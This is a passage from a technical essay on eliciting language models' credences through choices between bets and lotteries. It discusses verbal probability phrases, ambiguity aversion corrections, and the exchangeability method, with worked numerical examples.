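The agreement breaks down further along the list. Qwen2.5-7B has lower figures for "likely", "probable", "somewhat likely" and "possible" than for "highly unlikely". Llama-3.1-8B has figures between 31% and 37% for "possible", "somewhat likely" and every phrase from "uncertain" down. People put "somewhat likely" at 70% and "highly unlikely" at 10%, so Llama seems mostly to have ignored the phrase and switched to the lottery once the lottery's chance of winning passed about a third. Its 33% for "unlikely" might have looked like a reasonable interpretation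 on its own.

The models' numbers also don't agree well with people's. Averaged over all 14 phrases, the gap between a model's figure and the human one ranged from 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 29 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini did no better than a model that matched every phrase to a 50% lottery, which would have an average gap of 28 points. GPT-5-Mini had a gap of 23 points, while Mistral-7B, a much older and weaker model, had a gap of 15.

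Part of the gap may come from the human figures, which Wang and colleagues took from *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). Participants in that study read that a speaker believed something was, for example, "likely", and gave a percentage for the speaker's belief. They never chose between the phrase and a lottery, so the comparison is between people's stated probabilities and models' choices. We don't know at what chance people would switch if they had to bet.

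For the six favourable phrases, from "highly likely" to "possible", 40 of the 42 figures across the seven models are below the human figure. Either a dislike of unknown chances or a habit of picking K would produce this pattern, but neither explains why Llama and Mistral put "highly unlikely" near 30%, far above the human figure of 10%. Those two models probably responded weakly to the words.

A later stage of the experiment partly tests whether the figures also fit the models' other choices. Wang and colleagues had first given the models 35 choices between lotteries with numerical chances and fitted prospect theory to the results. Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and its parameter γ equals 1 when a chooser doesn't distort probabilities. Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical chances with phrases, picked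 using each model's own figures, and fitted the theory again.

If a model's figure for a phrase captured how it treats that phrase in general, γ should have stayed about the same. With phrases in both options, γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74 for Qwen2.5-14B and fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-32B. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that vague language destabilizes models' decisions. Another explanation is that the figures were poor measurements. For Qwen2.5-7B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance because its figure was 8.9%. Wang and colleagues also note that they measured the phrases in a slightly different context from the one where they used them. Under either explanation, a figure from one set of choices did not reliably predict how a model would treat the same phrase in another.

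### The first version of the experiment

Wang and colleagues first tried a different set of expressions, taken from research on how reliable an answer sounds. They couldn't use the results, so they switched to the 14 phrases.

In some cases the response curve crossed one half several times, so there was no single indifference point. With the expression "It's undoubtedly to", for example, Qwen2.5-7B's count of lottery choices rose and fell as the lottery's chance of winning increased. In other cases the curve crossed one half in the wrong place. The same model preferred a lottery with a 15% chance of winning to an option described as "It's extremely certain to win $100".

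Wang and colleagues suggest three causes. The expressions were often whole clauses, with extra words that may have affected the choice. The researchers had also rewritten first-person expressions in the third person, turning "I am not confident, maybe it's" into "It's not confident, maybe can". Finally, such expressions may be too unstable to have a fixed probability, even for people.

The first two causes are plausible because some of the rewritten expressions aren't grammatical English. A model that can't interpret option U may choose K because K is clear. The new list of phrases was shorter and cleaner, but the prompt changed too, so it's unclear which change improved the results. After both changes, Qwen2.5-7B still put "likely" at 4.8%.

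Earlier choices kept in the prompt could also make a curve zigzag, for example if the model alternated between K and U. Wang and colleagues say they kept up to 15 past decisions to imitate a human subject, although their table of settings lists a history length of 10. The question with "extremely certain" is headed "lottery 2", and 15% is the second value on the grid, which suggests that the questions went up the grid in order, possibly in one conversation.

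Carry-over is less likely to have affected the published figures. According to the instructions in HKUST-KnowComp's *MarPT*, the repository with the experiment's code, the phrase test sends the model raw text, while the other two stages use multi-turn conversations. This isn't conclusive, because raw text can also include earlier choices. Raw text may also make the results less predictable, because developers train chat models on text with special markers around each turn, and a model may behave differently when those markers are missing. Running each question in a fresh context, in the model's usual chat format, would remove both doubts.

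The redesign also shows why clean results can be hard to interpret. Keeping only the expressions that give a single crossing makes the curves tidier whether or not the method has improved. Wang and colleagues published the failures, which lets readers take this into account. Publishing the count at every value of p would also help, because a single figure per phrase can't show whether a curve crossed one half more than once.

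### A betting game with a known answer

A blogger has run an informal test using a bet whose probability can be calculated exactly. The idea came from *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that any agent able to pursue a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

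The blog post *Turns out general agents contain world models* explains the proof. An observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as succeeding more than 10 times in 50 attempts and succeeding 10 times or fewer. The observer moves the threshold until the agent switches from one goal to the other. The chance of any number of successes follows a standard formula, so the observer can use the switching point to calculate the probability of success on a single attempt.

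The betting game replaces the threshold with a payoff. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, the model chooses between two bets on one roll of a fair 1,024-sided die. Bet A pays $50 if the die shows a prime number. Bet B pays y dollars if it doesn't. The prompt tells the model to maximize its expected winnings and to reply with only a letter.

The blogger varied y to find the tipping point y*, at which the model switches between the bets. If the model gives probability p to a prime, the two bets are equally good when

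50p = (1 − p)y*, or p = y*/(50 + y*).

There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the correct probability is 172/1,024 = 0.168 and the correct tipping point is $10.09. A model that switched at $20 would be acting as if the chance of a prime were 20/70 = 0.286.

This calculation assumes that the model cares only about expected winnings, because the two bets have different prizes. A player with utility √x for money who knew the right probability would switch at about $2.04, and the formula would then give 0.039. The game therefore lacks the main advantage of a matching probability. The instruction to maximize expected winnings can make up for this only if the model follows it.

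The blogger ran the game several times per model at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 switched at payoffs that implied too high a probability of a prime. Mistral Large varied the most. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever switched, and its tipping point implied a probability of around 0.0001. At that probability, bet B would need to pay only half a cent to be as good as a bet that pays $50 on a prime.

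Sonnet 4 probably didn't think primes were that rare. It may have picked the bet that was more likely to win and ignored the payoffs, or it may have had a habit of answering "B". The non-prime bet was always labeled B and listed second, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right. When the blogger asked the models directly for the probability, again without reasoning, they all came close to the right answer. In this game, the stated probability was more accurate than the one inferred from choices.

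Choosing was also harder than stating a probability, which only requires the model to estimate the share of primes. To choose well, the model also has to multiply each probability by a payoff and compare the results without writing anything down. When the models could reason first, they all found the exact tipping point.

In a follow-up, *Adding Facts and Watching LLMs Snap to Rationality*, the blogger added the steps of the calculation to the prompt one at a time, first the probabilities of the two bets and then their expected values. The model was still forbidden to reason in its reply. Most models reached the correct tipping point only once they had both expected values, so at least some of the error came from the arithmetic rather than from a mistaken belief about primes. Two models from the LFM family needed fewer steps with the 1,024-sided die, but with a 653-sided die the 7-billion-parameter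 LFM model behaved much like OpenAI's models.

These posts are weak evidence, because the follow-up had only three runs per model and the test used one kind of event, one wording and one order of options. Still, they suggest that a payoff sweep is a poor way to read credences from one-letter answers. A lottery with a known chance p of winning the same $50 prize would avoid the multiplication, since the model would only need to judge whether the chance of a prime is greater than p. The correct matching probability would be 16.8%, which makes this die a useful control for events whose chance a model can estimate but probably can't look up.

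### Real events

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which language models choose between bets on real events and lotteries with known chances, though one may well exist. The direct evidence for the method on language models therefore consists of Wang and colleagues' tests with phrases, which involve no uncertain event, and a few blog posts that don't use lotteries.

Other experiments use beliefs about events but don't match bets to lotteries. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* offers a choice between a sure 100 and a bet that pays 100/p* if an event happens. Someone who values money linearly takes the bet when their credence in the event is above p*. With p* = 0.25, the choice is between 100 for certain and 400 if the event happens. A cautious chooser would need a higher credence to take the bet, as in any comparison with a sure sum.

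*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the actions they take. Suppose a model says that rain is 30% likely on each of 200 days, and advises an umbrella on 100 of them. If 30% is really its credence, rain should be equally common on the days with and without that advice. If it rains more often on the umbrella days, the model's advice must have used information that its stated probability left out. The same test works for credences measured in any other way, including matching probabilities.

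There is also some reason to expect matching probabilities to add little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder fitted a single underlying belief to each model's many answers about a case, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power one stated probability could recover. The share was over 90% for the best models. It was significantly lower for weak models, but their actions depended much less coherently on the underlying belief, so matching probabilities might do no better than stated ones.

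## Separating belief from dislike of unknown chances

People often prefer a bet with known chances to one with unknown chances, even when they think both are equally likely to pay. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 green ones, and another holds 100 red and green balls in an unknown proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball at random from either urn, and win $20 if the colour matches. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) reports that Ellsberg expected people to choose the 50/50 urn even though they don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, and that many experiments later confirmed this.

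Suppose someone with this preference matches "red from the unknown urn" to a 42% lottery. She is just as willing to bet on green, so she matches green to 42% too. These can't both be her credences, because they add up to 0.84 and the ball is certain to be red or green. Since she treats the two colours as exchangeable, her credence in each is 0.5. The 0.08 difference for each colour comes from her dislike of unknown chances.

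Decision theorists disagree about whether this attitude is reasonable. Ellsberg defended it, while Howard Raiffa argued that it leads to incoherence. Someone who dislikes the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name, and then has exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. The dislike lowers the matching probability whether or not it is reasonable, so the disagreement doesn't matter for measurement.

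### Betting on what you know

The error can also go in the other direction. Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis is that people like to bet on their own judgment in areas where they feel knowledgeable and dislike doing so where they feel ignorant.

In a test of this, 55 students answered 30 four-choice general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. For half of the questions, they then chose between a bet that their answer was right and a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. If a student was 75% confident, for example, the lottery was a draw from 100 numbered chips, 75 of which won.

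Students preferred the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and preferred to bet on their own answers when it was higher. A general dislike of unknown chances would have led them to prefer the lottery at every level of confidence. The students who played for money had an average confidence of 60% but were right 47% of the time, so the lottery was on average the better option for them.

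Heath and Tversky explain the pattern by credit and blame. An expert who wins gets credit for knowing the subject, while a novice who wins was lucky and a novice who loses looks ignorant. The pattern could also arise because students misstated their probabilities. If students who were 90% sure tended to write 80%, they would prefer the bet on their own answer to the matched lottery even if they had no preference for betting on subjects they knew. However, Benoît and colleagues found that students inflate bets on themselves, which gives some support to Heath and Tversky's account and doesn't depend on comparing choices with stated probabilities.

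Heath and Tversky also asked 184 people to choose between guessing whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. Of these, 67% chose tomorrow. The chance is unknown in both cases, but somebody already knows yesterday's result. If a language model had learned this preference, its matching probabilities would be lower for facts it could have known than for forecasts held with the same credence, so no fixed correction would work for both.

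### Measuring the opposite event

A simple check is to measure the matching probability of the opposite event as well. Credences in an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Suppose a model matches "at least 1.0 mm of rain falls in De Bilt" to a 42% lottery and the opposite to a 38% lottery. If the model has a single credence in rain, the sum of 0.80 falls short of 1 because of something other than belief, such as a dislike of unknown chances.

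The second bet has to win exactly when the first one loses. In the prompt used earlier, the rain bet loses if KNMI publishes no figure. If a bet on "less than 1.0 mm" also loses in that case, the two credences should add up to slightly less than 1.

The set-up can also cause a gap. An uncorrected order bias toward the lottery lowers both figures. The word "bet" could lower them too if only the event option used it, since Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models demand higher probabilities under bet wording. The researcher can check for such effects with a fair die. If the figures for "shows 5 or 6" and "shows 1 to 4" also add up to 0.80, dislike of unknown chances can't be the explanation, because the die's chances are known.

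A gap can be corrected in two ways. Dividing by the sum gives 0.42/0.80 = 0.525, and adding half of the gap gives 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52. The results are close only because rain is about as likely as not here. If the figures were 0.70 and 0.10, the sum would still be 0.80, but dividing would give 0.875 and adding would give 0.80.

To see why they differ, we need a second kind of ambiguity attitude. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* describes insensitivity to likelihood, a tendency to treat uncertain events as if they were all close to fifty-fifty. A simple formula covers both dislike of ambiguity and insensitivity:

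m(E) = τ + κP(E),

where m(E) is the matching probability and P(E) is the credence. The formula applies to events that the agent considers neither impossible nor certain. If κ is 0.7, a rise of 0.10 in credence raises the matching probability by only 0.07. The constant τ moves all the matching probabilities up or down together.

Adding half of the gap assumes that κ is 1, so that ambiguity takes the same amount off every event. Dividing by the sum assumes that τ is 0, so that ambiguity takes off the same proportion. But the data don't favour either assumption. Subtracting the formula for not-E from the formula for E gives 0.42 − 0.38 = κ(2P(E) − 1), so

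P(E) = 0.5 + 0.02/κ.

The credence is 0.52 if κ is 1, 0.55 if κ is 0.4, and 0.70 if κ is 0.1. For each κ, some τ fits both measurements exactly, so the two measurements can't determine the credence, κ and τ together.

Matching probabilities can sum to exactly 1 and still differ from the model's credences. With τ = 0.15 and κ = 0.7, a credence of 0.90 in an event gives matching probabilities of 0.78 for the event and 0.22 for its opposite. They sum to 1, but the first is 0.12 too low.

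### The three-event method

*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to measure both attitudes without knowing the agent's credences. The researcher divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which must happen, and measures a matching probability for each event and for its opposite. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory behind the method and shows that this kind of data can also be used to estimate the credences.

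For example, the highest temperature in De Bilt on 14 March 2027 could be below 10.0 °C, from 10.0 to 12.9 °C, or at least 13.0 °C. Suppose a model's matching probabilities for these three events are 0.40, 0.26 and 0.19, and those for their opposites are 0.40, 0.54 and 0.61.

The three credences add up to 1, whatever they are. By the formula, the matching probabilities of the three events therefore add up to 3τ + κ. The credences in the three opposites add up to 2, so their matching probabilities add up to 3τ + 2κ. This gives

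3τ + κ = 0.40 + 0.26 + 0.19 = 0.85

3τ + 2κ = 0.40 + 0.54 + 0.61 = 1.55.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives κ = 0.70, and then τ = (0.85 − 0.70)/3 = 0.05. The credence in the coldest band is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.70 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the middle band and 0.2 for the warmest.

| Highest temperature | Matching probability | Matching probability of the opposite | Divided by the sum | Half of the gap added | Three-event credence |
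|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10.0 °C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10.0 to 12.9 °C | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.325 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 13.0 °C or above | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.2375 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The two-event repairs overstate both of the less likely bands. Their results can't all be right, because they add up to about 1.06 in one column and 1.15 in the other, instead of 1.

In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues summarize the attitudes with two indexes. The aversion index is 1 − 2τ − κ, or 0.20 here, which is twice the average amount by which the six matching probabilities fall short of the credences. The insensitivity index is 1 − κ, or 0.30. When this model's credence in an event is below 1/6, its matching probability is higher than its credence, so it would rather bet on the event than on a lottery with the same chance of winning. People often behave this way too, avoiding ambiguous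 bets on likely events and seeking them out when the event is unlikely.

### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that the same τ and κ apply to all six bets. *Belief hedges* gives an example where they don't. An urn holds balls numbered 1 to 90. Balls 1 to 30 are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the three events are "red", "not red and odd" and "not red and even", each has a known chance of one third, and the method finds no ambiguity attitude. If they are "red", "black" and "yellow", the method may find one, but the result averages over one colour with a known chance and two with unknown chances. Taking all three events from one quantity, such as a temperature, is safer, although a model could still have more information about some bands than others.

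The researcher can test this assumption with the six measurements. If it holds, the measurements for an event and its opposite should have the same sum, 2τ + κ, for every pair. In the example, all three sums are 0.80. If they were 0.80, 0.95 and 0.70, and noise couldn't explain the differences, the researcher shouldn't trust the corrected credences.

A straight line also fits badly near 0 and 1. Baillon and colleagues recommend using events with credences between 0.05 and 0.95. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) tested very unlikely events and found that people gave such an event more weight on its own than as part of a larger event. About a third of their subjects were close to neutral toward ambiguity, so some agents may need little correction.

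Noise in the six estimates carries over into the answer. It helps to use each event together with its opposite:

P(E) = 0.5 + (m(E) − m(not E))/(2κ).

For the warmest band this gives 0.5 + (0.19 − 0.61)/1.4 = 0.2, as before. Suppose the researcher measures 0.25 for that band instead of 0.19 but gets the other five figures right. The estimate of κ falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and that of τ rises from 0.05 to 0.09, while the credences come out at 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. The measured attitudes are thus more sensitive to measurement error than the credences. The three sums would also be 0.80, 0.80 and 0.86, and the mismatch suggests a problem.

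If each of the six estimates has an independent standard error of 0.02, the standard error of κ is √6 × 0.02, or about 0.05. The credences have standard errors of about 0.02, no worse than the raw measurements. But if κ were only 0.2, their standard errors would grow to 0.06 or 0.07. At κ = 0, the agent treats every uncertain event alike, so its matching probabilities contain no information about its credences.

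The correction is also expensive. With the four-form grid of 2,200 replies per event, one set of three temperatures takes 13,200 replies. (Comparing one event bet directly with another would cancel the attitude instead of estimating it.)

The last formula doesn't contain τ, which is useful for language models because anything that adds the same amount to all six matching probabilities drops out, including a leftover pull toward the lottery. κ absorbs a general pull toward 0.50. The credences can therefore be right even if neither pull has anything to do with ambiguity. But because τ and κ can include such pulls, they are hard to interpret as attitudes toward ambiguity unless the die controls show neither pull.

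The method may also help compare one-letter answers with answers given after reasoning. In the 2018 experiment, Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse to ambiguity. If switching off a model's reasoning lowers κ but leaves its corrected credences about the weather unchanged, its choices have only become less responsive to those credences.

### What experiments on language models have found

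*Sparks of Rationality*, a 2026 study, gave models a version of Ellsberg's problem. In a typical prompt, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, while the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid $30. The prize varied across prompts, and the order of the options was random.

The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that most of them chose the known urn nearly every time, and describes this as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. The instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral at first.

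The result gives good evidence about the direction of these models' preference, but not about its size. Under the logistic response curve, a model with indifference point m and noise scale s chooses a known 50% lottery with probability σ((0.5 − m)/s). All three of these models would choose the known urn 99.3% of the time:

| Matching probability of red from the unknown urn | Noise scale | Share choosing the known urn |
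|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.002 | 99.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 99.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 99.3% |

The first model would give up one percentage point of winning chance to avoid the unknown urn, and the last would give up 25. At temperature zero, even the slightest preference can lead a model to choose the known urn 100% of the time. A model that considers the urns equally good may also choose the known one to break ties. The comparison with people is doubtful for the same reason. If 70% of people choose the known urn, that mostly reflects how many people have the preference, while a model's share depends on how consistently that one model acts on it.

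A change in the share of known-urn choices is also hard to interpret. When the researchers altered models' internal activations to try to make them act sad, two models chose the known urn less often. Their dislike of ambiguity may have weakened, but a wider noise scale would also move the share toward 50% without changing the matching probability.

To measure the strength of the preference, the researcher could keep the unknown urn fixed and lower the number of red balls in the known urn from 25 to 24, 23 and so on. A model that switches to the unknown urn when the known urn has 24 red balls out of 50 barely dislikes ambiguity. A model that still takes the known urn with 15 red balls prefers a 30% chance of winning to a bet that has a 50% chance by symmetry.

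The prompt should also offer a bet on black. Since only red paid, a model could have avoided the unknown urn because it suspected that whoever filled it had put in few red balls. That belief alone can't explain the choices of a model that matches each bet, red and black, to a lottery with a 0.40 chance of winning.

Other experiments add little on this point. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 six classic questions about preferences, including one based on Ellsberg's. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The trend suggests that more capable models had picked up more human attitudes, but these totals don't show which models gave the typical human answer to the Ellsberg question.

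Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used Ellsberg-style urns to estimate how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility. The statistical model doesn't allow for ambiguity aversion, so the study couldn't test for it. In Helzner's simulations, ordinary choices gave much better estimates of how consistently an agent maximized expected utility than of its beliefs or utilities, because a change in the estimated beliefs could make up for a change in the estimated utilities. Fitting beliefs to such choices instead of matching probabilities may therefore be unreliable. Using the same two payoffs on both sides of every choice avoids this problem.

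### When the credence may be a range

So far we have treated the missing 0.20 as something to remove from the measurement. Some philosophers and economists would say it is part of the belief. In their view, someone who knows nothing about the unknown urn has a range of credences in red rather than a single one.

The best-known version is maxmin expected utility, due to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The agent has a set of probabilities and values each bet using the one least favourable to it. If her probabilities for rain run from 0.42 to 0.62, her probabilities for no rain run from 0.38 to 0.58, so she values a bet on rain at 0.42 and a bet on no rain at 0.38. These are the two matching probabilities from the complement check. They fall short of 1 by 0.20, which is the width of her range. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that such an agent's two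 matching probabilities are single numbers that add up to at most 1 and mark the extremes of her set.

The three-event data fit both readings equally well. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.7 to a fixed set of credences and weight 0.3 to a probability distribution that could be any at all. If the fixed credence in the coldest band is 0.5, her range for that band runs from 0.35 to 0.65. If she gives weight 5/6 to the lower end and 1/6 to the upper end, she values the bet at 5/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.65 = 0.40, the same figure as before. The other five figures also match. *Belief hedges* shows that this holds in general, so an insensitivity of 0.30 can equally be the width of a range. By contrast, *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023) keeps a single probability for each event and applies a weighting function that depends on the source of the uncertainty.

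Other observations could help separate belief from dislike of unknown chances. Halevy and colleagues asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, a subject could report an interval of matching probabilities instead of a single one. If the random lottery's chance of winning fell inside the interval, she received the bet or the lottery with equal probability. She could also choose a random mixture of the two bets.

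Someone with a single credence and no ambiguity attitude gives two numbers that add up to 1, and never mixes unless both are 0.5. A maxmin agent also gives single numbers, but she may mix, because mixing protects her against the worst case. If a subject reports 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes and mixes them equally, neither theory fits. Many choices in the experiment were consistent with a single credence. The common theories with sets of probabilities almost never fit the rest, and Halevy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes can't rank the two options. Helzner mentions a similar view from the philosopher Isaac Levi, that two acceptable options may be incomparable instead of equally good.

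A flat stretch in the response curve, described earlier as a possible sign of a range, would suggest that the language model can't rank the options there. It wouldn't reveal a maxmin agent, because such an agent has one indifference point for each bet, as does an agent with a single credence. The researcher could also allow the answer "no preference" and measure the range of p over which the model gives it.

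A researcher could try to distinguish a maxmin agent from one with a single credence and a dislike of unknown chances by changing the evidence. Suppose the model reads several detailed forecasts that all put rain at about 50%. A maxmin agent's range of credences should narrow, so the sum of its matching probabilities for rain and no rain should rise toward 1. With a single credence and a fixed dislike of unknown chances, the sum would not change. But the competence hypothesis predicts that people's dislike weakens when they feel better informed. If the model's dislike also weakened with more information, the sum would rise under either explanation. The test would therefore clearly favour one explanation only if the sum did not rise, which would point to a single credence with a fixed dislike.

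## Comparing events with events instead of lotteries

The last section estimated how much a model dislikes unknown chances and corrected for it. Another approach is to have the model choose between bets on two events, with no lottery. If nobody has told the model the chance of either event, a general dislike of unknown chances gives it no reason to prefer one bet to the other.

Economists call this the exchangeability method. Baillon (2008) tested it on people in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011) used it in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* to measure what students believed about temperatures and share prices.

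For the highest temperature in De Bilt on 14 March 2027, the researcher looks for the value at which the model is equally willing to bet on either side. If the model would rather bet on "8.0 °C or above" than on "below 8.0 °C", but would rather bet on "below 12.0 °C" than on "12.0 °C or above", the dividing point must lie between 8.0 and 12.0 °C. A search like the ones described earlier, with repeated questions because the choices are noisy, might find it at 10.0 °C. Exactly one of the bets on "below 10.0 °C" and "10.0 °C or above" must win, and the model treats them as equally likely, so its credence in each is 1/2.

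The researcher then splits each half in the same way. For the lower half, the model might choose between "below 7.6 °C" and "from 7.6 to 9.9 °C". If the model is indifferent between these, its credence in each is 1/4. If the upper half splits at 12.4, the model's credence is 1/4 in each of four bands: below 7.6, 7.6 to 9.9, 10.0 to 12.3, and 12.4 or above. Another round of splits gives eight bands, each with a credence of 1/8.

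### What cancels

In each of these questions, the model only has to decide which of two events is more likely. The questions contain no probabilities, though a model that reasons may still write one down.

The ambiguity attitude also cancels. By the last section's formula, a model that is indifferent between bets on E and F must have τ + κP(E) = τ + κP(F), so P(E) = P(F) unless κ is zero. The researcher doesn't need to know τ or κ, or even to assume that the formula is linear. Abdellaoui and colleagues show that it is enough if a higher credence always makes the agent more willing to bet.

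However, the same rule has to apply to both events. Abdellaoui and colleagues expect this only within one source of uncertainty, meaning a group of events generated by a common mechanism, such as the temperature in one city. Ellsberg's two urns are separate sources.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method on 62 students, who bet on the temperature in Paris, the temperature in a distant country and the change in a French share index, all on a day about three months away. For Paris, the students' credences were close to the historical record since 1900. For the share index, they thought rises more likely than falls and expected larger swings than occurred that year. The method aims to measure what people believe, whether or not it is true, so these errors don't count against it.

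### How an early error spreads

The main drawback is that each split depends on the one before. Suppose the model's credence in "below 10.0 °C" is really 0.55, but the researcher records 0.50 because the search stopped in the wrong place. Even if the next splits are perfect, the two lower bands have credences of 0.275 each and the two upper bands 0.225 each, while the researcher records 0.25 for all four.

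An uncorrected order bias would be worse because it would affect every split. If the lower part always gets 55% of the credence, the errors in the outer bands double:

| Band | Recorded credence | True credence if only the first split is off | True credence if every split is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.3025 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.2475 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.2475 |
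| Highest | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.2025 |

Random errors also accumulate. If each split typically misses an even division by 0.05, the credence in a band is typically off by 10% of its value after one split, 14% after two and 17% after three.

To expose such errors, the researcher can start again from a different partition. One way is to offer a direct choice between the lowest band and the highest. In the third column of the table, the model should prefer the lowest band, because its credence in that band is higher by 0.05. Another way is to find the point that evenly splits the two middle bands combined, from 7.6 to 12.3. This point should be 10.0 again, but in the third column it would be the temperature that the model expects the day to stay below with credence 0.525, not 0.55. The difference of 0.025 corresponds to only about a quarter of a degree here, so this check needs a precise search.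 Repeating the first split can reveal random error but not a steady bias, which would give the same wrong answer twice.

Abdellaoui and colleagues used all three checks. On average, the students' answers passed nearly all of them. The exception was that the two midpoints for the distant temperature differed among students who bet without real money (p = 0.04). With so many tests, one such result could easily be chance. But averages can hide errors that go in opposite directions for different students.

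Another kind of error can occur even when the splits are perfect. Baillon found that the credences people reveal in this way may not add up. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, his experiment confirmed that people underestimate an event made up of one interval compared with one made up of separate pieces. In the De Bilt example, "from 7.6 to 12.3 °C" and "below 7.6 °C or at least 12.4 °C" should both have a credence of 1/2. Someone may still prefer to bet on the second, perhaps because naming two ways to win makes winning seem more likely.

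The researcher has to look for this problem deliberately, because the recorded figures always add up. The method gives half of each band's credence to each of its parts, whatever the model's other choices would have been. Models' forecasts often don't add up. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure to win from them. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold. A single set of splits would produce credences that add up even if the model's choices were equally incoherent.

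### Why people may game the questions

Because each answer in the chain determines the next question, paid subjects may also give false answers to get better bets later.

For example, suppose the researcher uses bisection to choose five questions, then pays out the subject's chosen bet on one of them, picked at random. In the first question, she chooses between bets on "below 13.0 °C" and "above 13.0 °C", and her credence in "below" is 0.8. If she answers honestly, the later questions approach 10.0 °C, where neither bet wins much more than half the time. If her chosen bet has an 80% chance of winning in the first question and about a 55% chance in each of the other four, her overall chance of winning is about 60%.

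Now suppose she falsely chooses "13.0 °C or above" in the first question. She has only a 20% chance of winning that bet, but the search moves up, so every later question offers her a bet that the temperature will be below some value higher than 13.0. She has at least an 80% chance of winning each of those bets, and at least a 68% chance of winning overall. The researcher ends up recording the midpoint of her beliefs as about 13.0, when it is 10.0.

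Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw (2012), in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, tested whether this happens. They paid only some subjects according to their answers. Within each group, some subjects could see that the questions formed a chain, while others got the questions in random order, which hid it. They report that subjects who were paid for their answers and got the questions in random order gave valid probabilities, and they attribute this to the subjects not noticing the chain. So hiding the chain seems to help, but it requires that people not know how the experiment works.

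It is easier to hide from a language model than from a person that each answer determines the next question. The researcher can ask each question in a fresh conversation, so the model never sees two questions from the same chain, and it gains nothing from better bets anyway. This solves the incentive problem, but an error in one answer can still affect the questions that follow.

### Placing a single claim on the scale

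Splitting a range works for a quantity such as temperature, but many claims are either true or false and have no range to split. To measure the model's credence in such a claim, the researcher can compare the claim with events whose credences are already known from splitting a range.

Neth calls the general idea the "method of fair lotteries", which extends Ramsey's test for a credence of one half. The researcher finds n events, exactly one of which must happen, such that the agent doesn't care which of them it must bet on to win the prize. Each event then has a credence of 1/n, and any k of them together have a credence of k/n. If the agent is indifferent between betting on a claim and betting on those k events, its credence in the claim is k/n. This works even for an agent like Bob, who gives bad outcomes extra weight, because two events with equal weight must have equal credence.

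Neth points out that this can check whether an agent considers a lottery fair but can't find a fair lottery. The exchangeability method can supply the events. Suppose its splits show that the model has credence 0.25 in a temperature below 7.6 °C and 0.375 in one below 8.8 °C, and the claim is that at least 1.0 mm of rain will fall in De Bilt on the same day. If the model would rather bet on rain than on "below 7.6 °C", but prefers "below 8.8 °C" to rain, its credence in rain is between 0.25 and 0.375. If the next split is at 8.2 °C and the model prefers rain to "below 8.2 °C", the range narrows to between 0.3125 and 0.375.

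Only the bands near the claim need splitting, so seven splits would narrow the credence to a range of 1/128. But each split requires its own noisy search, and an error in any search changes the result.

A lottery with 100 numbered tickets is much simpler because almost anyone would accept that the tickets are equally likely, so no chain of splits is needed. But "tickets 1 to 35 win" is another way of stating a 35% probability. Because that chance is known, a dislike of unknown chances affects the choice again. Matching the claim to numbered tickets therefore gives an ordinary matching probability.

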